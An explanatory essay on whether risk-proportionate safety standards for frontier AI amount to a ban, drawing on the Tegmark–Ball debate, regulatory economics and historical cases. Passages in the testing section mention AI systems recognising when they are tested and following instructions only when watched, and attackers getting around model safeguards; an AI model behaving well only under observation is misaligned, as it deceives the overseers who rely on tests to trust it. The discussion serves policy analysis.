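# Do safety standards in proportion to risk amount to a ban on innovation? The argument and the slippery-slope objection

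## What do the two sides disagree about?

A safety standard is a level of safety that a product must meet, with a way to check that it does. Governments set such standards for medicines, aircraft, cars and restaurant kitchens, and they usually set stricter ones for products that could do more harm. This follows the principle of proportionality, which is that a rule's burden should rise with the risk and go no further than the risk requires. In the 2020s, some researchers and politicians began to argue for extending this practice to artificial intelligence. Their opponents answer that such rules would work as a ban on new AI, or would grow into one. The second objection is a slippery-slope argument, which is an argument for refusing an acceptable step because it makes an unacceptable one more likely.

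Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Lawmakers have often identified them by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. The best-known threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which would take a machine doing a billion operations a second about three billion years.

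Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks, though people dispute the exact definition. The best-known campaign against building it has used two definitions. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it as AI that can outperform all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the less demanding standard of "most cognitive tasks".

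### The Tegmark–Ball debate

In late 2025 Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated that statement on Liron Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates. Tegmark, an MIT professor, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Ball was then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and had recently been the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

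The one-sentence statement dates from 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories, more than 71,000 by a later count, want a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In form this is a conditional ban, one that ends when its conditions are met. Its supporters disagree about whether to call it a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute's newsletter carried the headline *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

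Tegmark opened the debate by defending the prohibition. Ball objected that any such law would have to define superintelligence, and that the definition would probably catch useful systems. Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. In the transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast of the debate, *Superintelligence*, he describes an "FDA for AI", named after the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. A company with a powerful system would have to show independent experts that the system would not teach terrorists to make bioweapons and that the company could keep it under control. The regulator would turn the company away until it could show both. The company could choose how to meet the standard. He gives the example of nuclear reactors. By his account, a firm must calculate that its reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years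 before it may start building, but it may use any design that meets that limit.

Ball said that this was no longer a ban but "a kind of licensing regime", and Tegmark agreed. Under licensing, the government forbids an activity unless it has given permission. The label is accurate, because Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* as a government licence that depends on required experiments. But the label does not settle much of the disagreement, since Ball himself wants medicines to be licensed this way.

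Ball objected mainly to setting standards in advance. He argued that developers should be free to release new technology unless they are reckless or grossly negligent, that courts should deal with any resulting harms, and that standards should come later, from experience. He said the standards regulators write before they have that experience tend to be "unrealistic and burdensome". Such standards also lock in assumptions. For example, the FDA's trials measure average results across large populations, which makes them poorly suited to treatments tailored to one patient, and too many people now depend on the system for anyone to change it easily. Ball thought an AI regulator could end up being worse for both safety and innovation, and he doubted that anyone could write checkable safety claims for systems this general.

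Tegmark argues that learning from mistakes is a good strategy only up to a certain level of power. Beyond that level, he argues, even one mistake is too many, and developers should have to show that a technology is safe before proceeding.

Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* reports that Ball, in his closing remarks, noted that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the statement itself. This seems fair, because the signatories want to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas the lightest rule Tegmark proposed in the debate applies when a company launches a product. A company could obey that rule and still build a superintelligence for use inside its own data centres. Tegmark has since asked for both a safety standard and a ban, which no test result would lift. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an interview from the summer of 2026, he wanted AI companies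 to demonstrate safety before release, as drug makers do. He also wanted a "red line" against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human help.

### Four kinds of rule

Much of the confusion comes from using "regulation" for rules that work quite differently. Most of the examples below came up in the debate.

| Rule | Example | What a developer may do by default | Who must prove what |
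|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A customer hurt by a product sues its maker | Release without asking anyone | The injured person must prove, after the harm, that the product caused it and usually that the maker was at fault |
| Published standard | Seat belts in cars | Sell anything that meets the standard | The maker must comply; an authority that wants the product withdrawn must find the fault |
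| Pre-market approval | A new medicine | Not sell until the regulator agrees | The maker must prove before sale that the product is safe enough |
| Outright ban | A privately owned hydrogen bomb | Nothing | No proof helps; whoever wants the product must get the law changed |

The biggest change comes between a published standard and pre-market approval. If nobody knows whether a product is dangerous, it can be sold under liability or a published standard, but not under pre-market approval. Pre-market approval keeps a cough medicine off the market until its trial ends, but it could keep out an AI system for decades if nobody yet knows how to measure the system's risks.

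Real industries mix these rules. An inspector checks a restaurant's kitchen before it opens, and a customer with food poisoning can still sue. Ball pointed out that aviation rules cover even the chemistry of turbine blades and how a supplier's managers handle risk.

A conditional ban is harder to classify. Like pre-market approval, it forbids something until a condition is met. But a drug company can satisfy the FDA with evidence about its own drug, while no single AI company can produce a scientific consensus or public buy-in, so the 2025 statement is closer to a ban than the drug analogy suggests. The statement is still milder than what some politicians now want. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills to ban superintelligent AI have appeared in both the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a permanent ban, according to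 Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

### Three claims in one

A critic who says that a safety standard amounts to a ban may mean that the rule is itself a ban, that it will slow innovation, or that it will lead to a ban later. Any one of these claims can be true when the others are false. A law that makes companies publish their test results forbids nothing and costs little, but it might lead to stricter rules later. Drug approval takes a lot of time and money, but new medicines still reach the market.

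Whether a rule is itself a ban depends on its text and on who can comply. A rule that forbids nothing in its text is still a de facto ban if no developer can satisfy it in practice. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill itself would ban AI already in use, since that AI has, by the sponsors' own account, the traits the bill would outlaw. Readers can check this claim by comparing the listed traits with existing products.

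Tegmark's own approval rule would begin as a ban on superintelligence but on almost nothing else. He would sort AI systems into four classes by risk, roughly as regulators do with drugs, and translation software would face very easy requirements. He expects a "golden age" of medical treatments and self-driving cars to follow. For superintelligence, he said, "nobody would be able to make a safety case yet", meaning a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. He supports this initial ban and thought a wait of 20 years would be fine.

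Researchers can measure how much, if at all, safety standards slow innovation. They can compare products with similar ones under lighter rules, looking at how long they take to reach the market, what testing costs and how many never arrive. The comparison should also include the harm that testing prevents. In a June 2026 passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argued that a company earns high margins on a new frontier AI model in the few months before competitors catch up, so "every week of delay" reduces the time it has to recover its costs.

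Tegmark accepts that standards would slow some things down. As early as 2023, he said in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that standards should "slow down the riskiest developments" so that governance could catch up. But he disputes their effect on the rest of the field. He guesses that the leading AI companies spend about 1% on safety, and says that drug companies devote far more to trials and safety because the first firm to meet the standard makes the money. He expects AI companies to respond similarly. His prediction rests on an analogy, so its strength depends on the record of industries that already test their products.

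The claim that a limited rule will later lead to a ban is a forecast about politics, so reading the rule can't settle it. The useful evidence is how many limited rules in the past grew into bans, how many stayed the same or were loosened, and what caused the changes. Ball suggested that a limited rule could grow into a ban because, once an approval body exists, people whose jobs or businesses AI threatens will press it to refuse approval for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Tegmark said he could "totally see things like this getting very political".

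Events in 2026 gave Ball some support. In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a testing programme for frontier models, which the administration called voluntary. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that before the end of that month the government had revoked public access to Fable, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT 5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request. He called the result a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, largely agreed. This is decent evidence that a voluntary rule can become mandatory in practice within weeks, but weaker evidence that standards lead to bans, because there was no standard. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company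 had to do to get its model cleared.

### The common ground

The two men disagree less than the title of their debate suggests. Ball said that he wants drugs tested before people take them, but he thinks the FDA needs deep reform. He has also backed AI laws, though in 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at AI models that could contribute to extreme cyberattacks or biological attacks. He said at the time that a model capable of slow, deliberate reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI released one, o1, at about the time the governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Ball supported a narrower successor, SB 53, despite its training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with an interview podcast, that this type of rule would "age really poorly".

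Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI law should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. By June 2026, according to SmarterX, Ball wanted government-certified independent auditors to check each laboratory against its own published safety framework. In the table above, this counts as a published standard with an inspector, although each company writes its own standard.

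Ball also grants that liability handles extreme risks badly. If someone used an OpenAI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion in damage, he said, a lawsuit would bankrupt OpenAI and leave the victims mostly uncompensated. He called such risks a classic case for public policy beyond the courts. He prefers to act at physical choke points, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders for pathogens.

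Tegmark accepts trial and error for most technology. After people invented cars, some died in crashes, and seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits followed. He thinks this worked well and would keep the approach for everything below a certain level of risk, which in his view includes most AI. His examples of such AI were self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

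The two sides still disagree about where that level lies and how much time there is. Shapira asked both men for the probability of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction if governments added no further regulation. Ball said about 0.01%, a figure he later described as made up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90%. Ball expects standards for general AI models to emerge over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, Ball answered "maybe". Tegmark thinks this is too late. Ball thinks it is risky to regulate early because, as he told 80,000 Hours, "regulation invites path dependency", and a bad early choice about a poorly understood technology could be hard to undo.

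They also place the burden of proof on different people. Tegmark puts it on the company that wants to release a system, while Ball puts it on whoever wants to create the regulator and says that for AI nobody has met it yet. But if someone could turn the fear of losing control into a concrete test with an acceptable threshold, Ball would be willing to make it a requirement, and he guessed that the laboratories would run it without a law.

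Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that Tegmark was still asking for an "FDA for AI" in September 2026. Ball has since moved to OpenAI, where he is Head of Strategic Futures, though he writes in his own name in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman were asking the laboratories to agree on this among themselves, which goes less far than the regulator Tegmark wants.

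## How is testing matched to risk?

European Union courts consider a rule proportionate if it is suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim; if it is necessary, meaning that no milder rule would work equally well; and if its benefit justifies its burden. A law requiring clinical trials for every new toothpaste would probably be suitable but unnecessary, because a list of permitted ingredients would protect people about as well.

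Governments often have to decide before scientists know how large a danger is. The precautionary principle allows them to act anyway, and the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how to do so proportionately. Officials should start from a scientific evaluation, compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and revisit the rule as evidence comes in. They should not expect to reduce risk to zero. The Commission wrote that a total ban "may not be a proportional response" in all cases, but that in certain cases it is the only possible one.

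So a ban can be proportionate if nothing milder gives enough protection. The Commission cites the ban on British beef exports during the mad cow disease crisis. The Court of Justice upheld that ban in 1998, reasoning that the EU could act before the seriousness of the risk was fully apparent.

The legal test restrains regulators less than one might hope. A rule has to be proportionate to the level of protection a government has chosen, and the Commission treats this choice as political. A government that chooses a very high level can therefore justify very strict rules. On complex questions, judges step in only when an EU institution has made a manifest error, misused its power or clearly exceeded it.

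In the EU, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, which the law treats as dangerous until a company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission was willing to shift the burden of proof to companies for other products case by case, but refused to make this a general rule. Tegmark's proposal would in effect add powerful AI to the exceptions.

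### A calculation

The third part of the legal test, weighing benefit against burden, can be written as a rough calculation. A regulator should require a test if

p × d × H > C + B

where p is the chance that the product is dangerous, d is the chance that the test would catch the danger, and H is the harm the product would do if it reached the public. C is the cost of the test, and B is the benefit that people lose while they wait for the result. The left side is the expected harm that the test prevents.

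The table applies this to a translation app and to a powerful AI model. All the numbers are invented.

| | Translation app | Powerful model, harm stops when it is withdrawn | Powerful model, harm cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger (p) | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance the test catches it (d) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Harm after release (H) | $10 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected harm prevented | $80,000 | $80 million | $800 million |
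| Cost of test plus lost benefits (C + B) | $6 million | $320 million | $320 million |
| Require the test? | No | No | Yes |

The last two columns describe the same model, with the same chance of danger and the same test. In the middle column, the regulator notices the problem and withdraws the model after a tenth of the damage, so it is better to release the model and watch it closely. In the right-hand column, withdrawal comes too late to help, as it would with stolen model weights or an engineered virus, which nobody can recall. The test is then worth more than twice what it costs.

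Delay can also do permanent harm. Dying while waiting for a good drug is as irreversible as being killed by a bad one, so B needs the same care as H.

Multiplying Ball's 0.01% chance of an extinction-scale catastrophe by the $100 trillion in damage from his imagined pandemic gives an expected loss of $10 billion, and extinction would presumably cost more. Tests that removed only a tenth of this risk would be worth $1 billion. The 0.01% was only a guess, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that Ball could accept the calculation and still oppose Tegmark's regulator. He doubts that anyone has a test that works, which means d is close to zero.

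The calculation can also lead to too much testing. If H is large enough, even a baseless guess at p will justify almost any test for almost any product. People who want a test should therefore give some evidence for their estimate of p.

### How strict should a test be?

A regulator that requires a test must also decide how hard it should be to pass. Drug regulators can mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. For a trial of a given size, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. By convention, trial designers hold the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%. They then enrol enough patients to have about an 80% chance of recognising a drug that works.

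Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the 2.5% would become if regulators tried to minimise the total harm to patients. They measured the harm from each mistake using American data on the burden of disease in 2010. A patient who takes a useless drug suffers its side effects, which they rated at 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). A patient who misses out on a good drug keeps the disease. They rated a disease's severity by adding its deaths to the years its patients live with disability (weighted by how bad the disability is), then dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. An earlier version of the study with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method in detail.

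They also count harm during the trial itself, when some participants take a useless drug or everyone else waits for a good one. They assume that the drug has a 50% chance of working, and then search for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost. For a given trial size, the best pass mark is

s/2 − ln(R)/s

Here R is the harm from rejecting a good drug divided by the harm from approving a useless one, and s is how far a good drug is expected to beat the placebo in a trial of that size, in standard errors (a measure of the noise in the result). If the two mistakes are equally bad, R is 1 and the pass mark is halfway between the average scores of a useless drug and a good one. For pancreatic cancer, R is about 10 and s is about 2.8, which gives a pass mark of about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96. A useless drug would score above 0.6 by chance about 28% of the time.

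These are some of the results from the 2015 version:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
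| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version, the usual standard of 2.5% was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases, for which the best figure was higher, and too lenient for the other five. But all 25 are leading causes of early death in the United States, and prostate cancer is mild only compared with the others. The standard would probably have been too lenient for many more diseases in a sample that included conditions like hay fever and acne.

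The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if a pancreatic cancer drug's chance of working rises from 50% to 60%, the best figure jumps from 27.9% to 51.2%. If the chance is 20%, their formula puts the best figure below 14%. Companies would also respond to an easier test by submitting weaker drugs, which would lower the chance that a drug works. And the study assumes the same harm from side effects for every drug, although some are much more toxic.

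American practice has moved slightly this way. A 2026 draft guidance from the FDA would allow some Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, to proceed without keeping to a fixed rate of false approvals (*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, 2026). The company must get the FDA's agreement and show how the trial would perform in a wide range of scenarios.

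### Testing first or suing later

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when liability, Ball's preferred approach, does better than regulation. In his model, a firm decides how much to spend on care to make an accident less likely. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will spend the right amount without a regulator, because it knows its own risks.

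This fails if the firm can't pay for the harm it does, or if its victims might not sue. Suppose the firm could do harm h, has assets y and faces a chance q of being sued. It will then act as if the harm were only q × min(h, y), the chance of a lawsuit times the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. A company worth $1 trillion that could do $100 trillion in damage would take only the care appropriate to $1 trillion in damage, even if it were certain to be sued.

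Shavell assumes that a regulator can't see how risky each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little. Regulation does better than liability if firms can't pay for the harm they might do, if victims seldom sue, or if firms are similarly risky. Using both regulation and liability is often best, and the standard can then be lower than it would be without liability. But if firms could pay for only a tiny share of the harm, liability gives them no reason to take more care than the standard requires.

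This is also the economic argument for risk tiers, which group products with similar risks under the same requirements. A regulator that can sort products into a few classes, as the FDA does with medical devices, no longer has to treat every product as if its risk were average.

Shavell's later article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), added administrative costs to the comparison. He concluded that regulators should directly control activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. His factors conflict for AI. Developers usually know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability, but they couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, and victims might struggle to trace one to a particular model.

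Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add learning over time. In their model, a product is either good or bad for society. The firm can pay to test it before release, and everyone keeps learning about it afterwards. The regulator can refuse approval, withdraw the product later or make the firm pay for harm. They assume that, without regulation, the firm would earn the same whether the product was good or bad, so it would release it at once and never withdraw it.

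Their answer depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If this benefit is small, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal standards at the ideal level and use liability to discourage firms from testing too many doubtful products. If the benefit is large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, firms test too little because they bear the costs and others get most of the gains. The regulator should then drop liability and make approval easier.

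Both of the model's main assumptions are debatable for AI. Ball told Tegmark he didn't think OpenAI, Anthropic or their rivals would release an AI system that seemed likely to threaten the government. If he is right, these firms do care whether a product is bad, and they need less regulation than the model implies. But the case for easy approval also relies on the regulator being able to withdraw a bad product before it does too much damage, which isn't possible for harms like the one in the right-hand column of the first table.

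Economists have also asked how quickly to adopt a technology whose dangers are still unclear, and their answers depend on how people learn about those dangers. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), assume that society learns as time passes and that industries may be unable to abandon the technology once they adopt it. They conclude that adoption should be gradual. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), assumes that people learn about harms by using the technology. Faster adoption then reveals harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse it later.

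*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) combines parts of both assumptions. In its model, the regulator learns more only once the activity has begun, and stopping it then is costly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that the regulator should sometimes promise in advance not to reopen its decision.

Each assumption fits some AI risks. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) expect AI to cause minor cyberattacks before major ones, because poorly defended systems will be breached first. People can learn from those attacks, and existing reporting systems will pick up many of them. This is close to the world Gans describes. But an engineered pandemic might come with no smaller version beforehand, in which case learning by use would be a very bad way to manage the risk.

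### Can anyone test a general AI system?

These calculations only work if someone can run a meaningful test, and Ball has two reasons to doubt this for AI. In Shapira's transcript, Ball says that regulators don't usually ask a company to "prove a negative". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks positive claims about parts, such as turbine blades, rather than making Boeing prove that a plane will never crash.

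Ball's other reason is that a general AI system has no single use. A regulator can check whether a turbine blade works, but a chatbot might write poetry, give legal advice and help to run a factory. He expects a regulator for such a system would need either enormous authority or a very narrow remit, and that politics would make a narrow remit unlikely. He prefers to regulate AI where it is used. He compares this to food safety, where health inspectors check the restaurant that serves a ham sandwich but nobody regulates the computers that helped get the ham there.

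The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because a safety standard can require a low probability of disaster instead of proof that disaster is impossible. The FAA checks parts, but it also requires that a system failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. Tegmark gave Ball a similar answer, saying that the government wants to know how often the whole plane fails.

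*Affirmative safety* (2024) applies this idea to AI. Regulators would list the disasters they care about and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to show that their risks stay below these limits. In the paper's illustrative list, the limit is 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for major harm from misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper doesn't specify whether these limits apply per year or per model, which would make a big difference.

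Nuclear power shows why the units matter. *Affirmative safety* gives the same figure for damage to a reactor's core that Tegmark gave as the legal limit on meltdowns, less than once in 10,000 years. It also mentions a limit of 0.1% on the risk of death from reactor accidents, which a footnote defines as 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. The second limit looks far more lenient, but the two numbers measure different things. Tegmark's number is right, but he overstates its legal force. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the 0.1% as a goal in a 1986 policy statement, and it uses the 1-in-10,000 figure as a benchmark for its decisions, not as a limit written into law. The benchmark also applies to each reactor separately. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so if all of them only just met it, the country could expect about one meltdown a century.

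A developer could run a system repeatedly to show that it has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs about 300,000 independent uses without a failure, which is feasible for software. But the tests have to resemble real use, and *Affirmative safety* cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are in a test. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass all 300,000 and still fail in real use.

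Nuclear engineers can't wait 10,000 years to see whether a reactor melts down, so they instead work out which combinations of failures would cause a meltdown and multiply the probabilities. If a meltdown requires three independent cooling systems to fail together, and each fails one time in 100, the chance is one in a million. This is why Ball and Tegmark are both partly right about regulation. Tegmark is describing the resulting probability, and Ball is describing the checks on parts that make it believable. An AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates, so its developer can't yet do the same calculation.

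*Affirmative safety* proposes three kinds of technical evidence to fill this gap: how the model behaves, what happens inside it and how its developer trained it. One suggested test starts with 100 models, an unknown number of which have learned to follow instructions only when somebody is watching. All of them give identical answers, and the developer has to identify the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. This test would give a clear result, but in 2024 the paper conceded that no research on models' internal workings had yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that mathematical guarantees for frontier models were rare.

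Ball's point about general systems is partly right too. Tegmark answers that regulators should list unacceptable harms instead of regulating uses. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said a rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would have been foolish because the next drug might damage the kidneys, so drug trials measure side effects of every kind. (He also said thalidomide harmed more than 100,000 American babies. It harmed around 10,000 worldwide, very few of them in the United States, where the FDA had not approved it.) This approach works for assessing harms. But the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, so it can weigh side effects against a known benefit. A regulator assessing a general AI model has no such benefit to weigh against the harms.

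In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell express doubts about copying drug approval for AI because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, risks can spread from one actor to another, and many companies help build and deploy a single system. They think better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems, so they argue more for waiting than against approval altogether.

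The proposal from Caputo and colleagues, who wrote up a meeting of experts at Oxford, depends less on precise numbers. Developers would sort each AI system into a risk tier by its expected harm, and each tier would have safeguards decided in advance. Where the data are good enough, as they may be for cyberattacks, the tiers would be defined by numbers. Where they aren't, developers would describe a set of disasters and judge how far a system had moved towards each one. If that also failed, they would base the tier on what the system can do. Developers would assign a preliminary tier before training and check it again during training, before release and whenever the dangers changed.

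They recommend safety buffers to deal with poor measurements. A system close to the border between two tiers would go into the higher one, and the buffer would be wider where measurements are less reliable or the possible harm is greater. This is sensible, but it means a developer could face heavy requirements either because a system is dangerous or because nobody has worked out how to measure its risk.

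These tiers also leave out the benefits lost when a system stays off the market. Caputo and colleagues agree that regulators should eventually count these benefits, but they think it is too hard to estimate, for example, how much a given model would help to cure cancer. For now, they would base the tiers on harm alone, which sets B to zero in the terms used earlier. A regulator that ignored B would require some tests that aren't worth requiring, most often for systems with moderate risks and large benefits. Leaving out B would matter less for the most dangerous systems, because H would outweigh almost any plausible B.

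Developers could choose how to reach a lower risk tier. If one safeguard cuts the risk as much as another at half the price, they could use the cheaper one, which would give them a reason to invent better safeguards. But Caputo and colleagues note that attackers can currently remove or get around the safeguards on AI models. An extremely capable system might therefore stay in the "unacceptable" tier whatever its developer did, and Caputo and colleagues would not allow anyone to deploy it while it was in that tier.

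## When does a safety standard amount to a ban?

If a developer can do nothing to get a system out of an "unacceptable" tier, the tier is a ban on that system. Lawmakers write some rules like this on purpose and others by accident. A safety standard works as a ban if any of these is true:

- No known method can meet it.
- Meeting it costs more than the product can earn.
- The regulator never decides.
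- Its definition forbids products that people already use every day.
- The research needed to meet it is itself illegal.

All of these have happened outside AI, and the older cases are easier to judge because people can see how they turned out.

### Pistols, clinics and sunscreen

A 2007 California law required every new model of semi-automatic pistol to stamp a microscopic code on each cartridge case as it fired, so that police could trace a gun from cases left at a crime scene. The requirement took effect in 2013, when the state's justice department certified that patents no longer restricted the technology. The department did not have to certify that anyone could build a reliable pistol this way, and for the next ten years no manufacturer introduced a pistol with this feature in California. Shops could keep selling models the state had already approved, so the law mostly kept out new designs.

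Gun makers argued in court that California's microstamping requirement was impossible to meet. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that judges cannot strike down a statute just because nobody can comply with it. A federal judge blocked the requirement in 2023, but on the ground that it violated the right to bear arms. California has since passed a law that would reinstate it in 2028 if the technology proves workable.

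Supporters of the law said that the manufacturers had refused to try. This is hard to rule out, because the companies best placed to find a method could keep selling their older models if they didn't find one. A rule that exempted existing AI models would give AI companies a similar reason to say that a standard is impossible.

Cost is easier to measure. A company will try to meet a standard only if

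q × V > C

where q is the chance of passing, V is what the product would earn if it passed, and C is the cost of trying. Suppose a product would earn $50 million, has a one-in-four chance of passing and needs $15 million of tests. Its maker will drop it, since a quarter of $50 million is only $12.5 million. The same tests wouldn't stop a product worth $500 million. A standard with a high fixed cost can therefore be a ban for small firms and a nuisance for large ones.

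A 2013 Texas law required abortion clinics to meet the building and staffing standards of surgical centres, and their doctors to have admitting privileges at a hospital within 30 miles. Upgrading a clinic to surgical-centre standards would have cost between $1 million and $3 million. The number of clinics fell from about 40 to about 20 as the admitting-privileges rule came into force, and both sides in the lawsuit accepted that the surgical-centre rule would leave seven or eight. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the US Supreme Court struck down both requirements because they did little for patients' health and put a substantial obstacle in the way of women seeking abortions. The court noted that childbirth was about 14 times more likely than abortion to kill the patient, yet Texas let midwives deliver babies at home. Standards in proportion to risk would not have been so much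 stricter for the safer procedure.

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion, and Texas now bans nearly all abortions outright. The 2016 ruling therefore no longer protects any clinic, but its method is still a good way to spot a de facto ban. The method is to count how many providers would stay open under the rule, then assess what the rule does for safety.

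A regulator can also keep a product off the market by not deciding whether to allow it. In 2002 the FDA set up a process for admitting sunscreen ingredients that people in other countries had used for years. By 2014 companies had applied for eight ingredients, some of them about a decade earlier, and the agency had not made a final decision on any. Congress then imposed deadlines, which the FDA met by replying that it needed more data on all eight. In December 2025 it proposed to admit one of them, bemotrizinol, about 25 years after Europeans began to use it.

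So a regulator can meet a deadline with an answer that isn't useful. A stronger remedy is to approve applications automatically unless the regulator objects in time. Before 1962, American law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. But this puts pressure on the regulator even when the evidence is poor. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, had to keep declaring the application incomplete to restart the 60-day period.

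### Sweeteners, cannabis and supersonic flight

In 1958 Congress added the Delaney Clause to American food law. It forbids the FDA to treat a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. In 1977, after rats fed large amounts of saccharin developed bladder tumours, the FDA proposed to ban it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and millions of people used it. Congress suspended the ban within the year and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the process by which saccharin causes tumours in rats doesn't seem to happen in humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

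The clause takes no account of how small a risk is. In 1987 a federal appeals court considered two dyes under a matching clause for colourings. The FDA had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 9 million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. Even if everyone alive used the second dye, it would probably not cause a single cancer. The court still held that the FDA could not approve either dye. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces of chemicals, the clause became stricter in practice, though its wording stayed the same.

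Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996 and replaced zero tolerance for them with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The clause still applies to additives. In January 2025 the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3, while saying that the mechanism by which the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans. The clause matches rules to risk poorly, but it never stopped companies from inventing sweeteners such as aspartame, which reached the American market in 1981, and sucralose, which followed in 1998.

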